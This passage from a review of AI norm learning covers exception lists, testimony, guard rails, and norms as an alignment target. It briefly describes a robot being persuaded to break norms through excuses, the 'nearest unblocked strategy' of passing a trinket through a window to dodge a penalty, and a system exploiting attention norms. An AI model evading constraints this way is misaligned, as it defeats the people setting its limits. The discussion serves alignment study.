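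A designer can add exceptions, but it is hard to know when the list is complete. Arnold and Scheutz's example is a duty to give directions to anyone who asks, if one knows the way. The duty lapses if the stranger asks where one's partner works, if the conversation takes place in a theatre, or if the stranger is a robber on the run. They suggest adding a condition that the situation is "normal", but the learner then has to learn what counts as normal.

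The rule learned in ShopWorld, G ((outside ∧ holding) → paid), has the same problem. If a clerk sets up a counter in front of the shop and asks customers to pay there, every customer who complies will break the rule by carrying her goods outside before paying.

Arnold and Scheutz divide the task into four learning problems: which situations call for which norms, what those norms are, which consistent set of them to follow when they conflict, and which of the remaining actions best achieve the agent's goals. They say researchers know how to solve only the last of these, and cite Kasenberg and Scheutz's 2018 work as an effort to learn the norms themselves. Situations are difficult to recognise because instances of the same situation may have no physical feature in common. For example, people ask for directions in hotel lobbies, in car parks and over the phone.

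They also doubt that training on human feedback would work, and ask whether 100 or 1,000 comparisons could convey a request like "show her some respect". They have no experiment to support this doubt, and it carries less weight for language models. Developers train these models on a great deal of text about why people have the rules they do, so a model may need few further examples. NormGym doesn't settle this because its norms are deliberately arbitrary and have no purpose to grasp.

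Some real norms may be like that too. Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study "silly rules", which a society enforces although they bring no material benefit. They propose that a society doesn't know in advance which of its rules matter, and that skill at enforcing one norm readily transfers to others, so enforcing a silly rule can be useful practice for enforcing an important one. If they are right, a robot that ignores a rule because it can find no purpose for it may still do some damage.

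If a robot reasons about the purposes of norms, people can also persuade it to break them. Arnold and Scheutz cite Sykes and Matza's 1957 work on how delinquents justify themselves, for instance by claiming that nobody got hurt or that they were serving a higher cause. A robot that accepts "the shop won't miss it" as an excuse for taking something is worse than one that takes the rule literally. Arnold and Scheutz recommend that a robot that reasons about norms make clear how far that reasoning extends.

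### Testimony, blame and justification

One reply to these difficulties is that people not only act but also tell one another what to do, blame those who don't, and give reasons. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, defines normativity by three kinds of behaviour: compliance, enforcement and commentary. On this definition, behaviour may well reveal norms, but recordings of compliance alone leave out most of the evidence.

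Language learning shows how the different kinds of evidence can work together. Demski, in *Learning Normativity*, points out that children hear plenty of mistakes and still learn to tell correct usage from incorrect. They can learn a lot about correct usage from common usage, though the two are not the same. People are better at recognising correct usage than at producing it, so their corrections contain information that their own speech lacks. Demski doesn't treat any source as final, because teachers make mistakes and the rules people can state hold only in typical cases.

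People may describe a norm without making its exact status clear. If a café regular tells a newcomer "you don't have to tip here", tipping may be optional or forbidden. Dempster-Shafer theory, which Sarathy and colleagues used for survey answers, suits such statements because it can assign evidence to "optional or forbidden" without dividing it between the two.

Suppose the newcomer considers the regular's statement 80 per cent reliable. A waiter whose manager is listening then tells her that everyone has to tip, and she considers this 40 per cent reliable. There are four combinations:

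| Reliable statements | Weight | What they support | Weight after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | a contradiction | discarded |
| the regular's only | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | optional or forbidden | 0.71 |
| the waiter's only | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | obligatory | 0.12 |
| neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | nothing | 0.18 |

The interval for "tipping is not obligatory" is 0.71 to 0.88. The interval for "tipping is forbidden" is 0 to 0.88, because neither statement helps distinguish a forbidden tip from an optional one.

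The newcomer can't see what the waiter thinks, but she can estimate from her own experience how often she would speak her mind with a manager listening. A robot has no such experience, so someone has to supply the reliabilities or find another way for it to learn them.

Testimony helps where recordings of behaviour are weakest. People can state a demand outright, and they can explain what to do in rare cases, such as a fire, even if none has been observed. A justification can also convey a rule's purpose. If someone tells the delivery robot "you're blocking the only ramp", that gives it a reason to move that also applies when someone with a pushchair needs the ramp.

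But testimony about a norm still only describes what people believe or demand. Olson, who works on norm learning at Northwestern University, argues that systems that learn purely from such evidence must "get lucky with ethical inputs". Olson wants to give them moral guard rails, basic norms they hold whatever people tell them. In a thesis on the subject, Olson (2025) says that Google Assistant doesn't know not to announce the weather while its user is asleep, and that healthcare robots could kill people because they don't understand how their actions affect human well-being. A hospital should not rely on its staff to teach a robot that killing is wrong, although a household can teach the assistant when to keep quiet.

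A robot with a built-in rule against theft could watch thirty shoplifters and still reject the norm "never pay". A person would have to write such rules by hand, so the robot would not infer the most important norms from behaviour, but it could still learn the many local conventions that way.

### Norms as a target for alignment

Some researchers propose aligning AI systems in general with norms. In Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI* (2024), Scheutz says the value alignment problem should be called "norm alignment".

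One argument for learning norms is that an AI system can avoid causing a catastrophe without knowing in detail what people value, as it would need to if it shaped the future without supervision. If people stay in charge and keep improving their systems, each system only has to avoid mistakes bad enough to end that process. Ordinary AI research will make progress on what systems should do, so safety research can concentrate on what they should not do. Many of these prohibitions are never written down. For example, people expect a cleaner not to smash the vases even if the contract doesn't mention them.

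Norms also seem easier to learn than values. Children learn norms, whereas adults have trouble saying what their values are. Researchers can already test norm learning, because they can easily tell whether a system has followed a familiar norm. But these points only compare learning norms with learning the whole of human values, so they don't show that learning norms is easier than other approaches to safety, such as building systems that accept correction.

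The argument combines three ideas that are worth separating:

- **Norms are mostly negative.** They tend to rule conduct out, although some require action, such as helping an injured person in the street. Prohibitions probably matter more for preventing a catastrophe.
- **Norms give incomplete guidance.** They leave many acceptable ways to behave, whereas a reward function ranks all of them.
- **Norms belong to groups.** A driver may not care which side of the road people use, as long as everyone uses the same one. A robot has to learn what the group has settled on, which it could not work out from the driver's own preferences.

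Prohibitions leave options open, so negative rules tend to give incomplete guidance. They do not depend on membership of a group, since constraint inference can learn prohibitions from a single demonstrator.

Incomplete guidance becomes a problem when a capable system pursues a goal within it. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes how a system may switch to the most similar unpenalised plan when designers penalise the one it would otherwise have chosen. For instance, a robot that must not be outside with an unpaid trinket could pass the trinket through the window to the robot's owner. Doing nothing isn't always safe either, as the robot in the curb cut showed.

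Norms also depend on the ordinary limits of human ability. People are allowed to say whatever others find interesting, and this does little harm because people have only a limited ability to hold each other's attention. A system that could find the most gripping possible sequence of words might follow the same norm and do great harm.

Communities develop norms for circumstances they have met, and powerful AI could change those circumstances faster than people can agree on new norms. Even a learner that had correctly inferred every existing norm would then have little guidance on what to do.

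### Later defences and criticisms

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that norms for AI systems should depend on their roles, so that a system serving one person in a particular task meets the standards appropriate to that task, and a general-purpose assistant meets the ideal of a good assistant. The paper treats people's choices between two answers as evidence about these standards, such as what counts as harmless. On this view, developers who train on those choices are not recovering a reward function that any person already has.

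This gives the learner a narrower target than all of human morality. It also gives a reason to train on choices from many people, who may share a standard for assistants even if they want different things from life. But someone still has to decide what a good assistant is, and people may disagree about that too.

A critic could reply that norms don't make the problem easier. A system that follows them literally will behave like the robot in the curb cut, and a system that follows their spirit has to understand what people care about, which is most of what value learning requires. One answer is that the system can consider several interpretations of a norm and act cautiously when they conflict. Another is that many roles have restrictions that take little insight to follow, such as not spending a client's money without permission. These answers are more convincing for systems that help people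 with existing jobs than for systems that do work no person has done before.

*Law-Following AI* proposes that designers build AI agents to obey human laws. Many things an agent can do with a computer are crimes or civil wrongs, and the article describes the risks as especially serious for agents that act with the power of the state. Legislatures write laws down and courts settle what they mean, so a learner doesn't have to infer them from behaviour. But most everyday norms, such as queueing, are not laws.

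In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) argues that AI should align with the changing normative systems of human societies, and that static documents such as constitutions are not enough. She says in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* that human values "are not ground truth, they are the equilibrium", meaning that they are features of how a group interacts. On this view, a norm learner can never finish learning, because the group may reach a different equilibrium, partly in response to the AI systems that join it.

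Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, use "equilibrium" differently, for a state in which a system's norms fit its members' values. The fit doesn't last, because members come and go and their values change. The researchers want methods that detect when the norms no longer fit, and then either refine the norms or influence the members' values. Refining the norms requires information that recordings of compliance don't contain, because people may keep following a norm they no longer believe in.

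Others object to treating a group's agreement as a standard at all. *Can AI learn human societal norms from social feedback*, a set of informal notes, raises the worry that training on a community's feedback could lead a system to treat consensus as the test of truth in general. *AI threatens to orchestrate sustainable social reform* argues that people would not want AI to align with human norms in a game called MAD Chairs, because people mistreat one another when they play it. It offers a proof that these norms are unsustainable because a clever enough player could overturn them, and reports that the frontier models it tested could not yet work this out on their own. The proof covers one game, so it supports only the claim that some human norms are bad targets.
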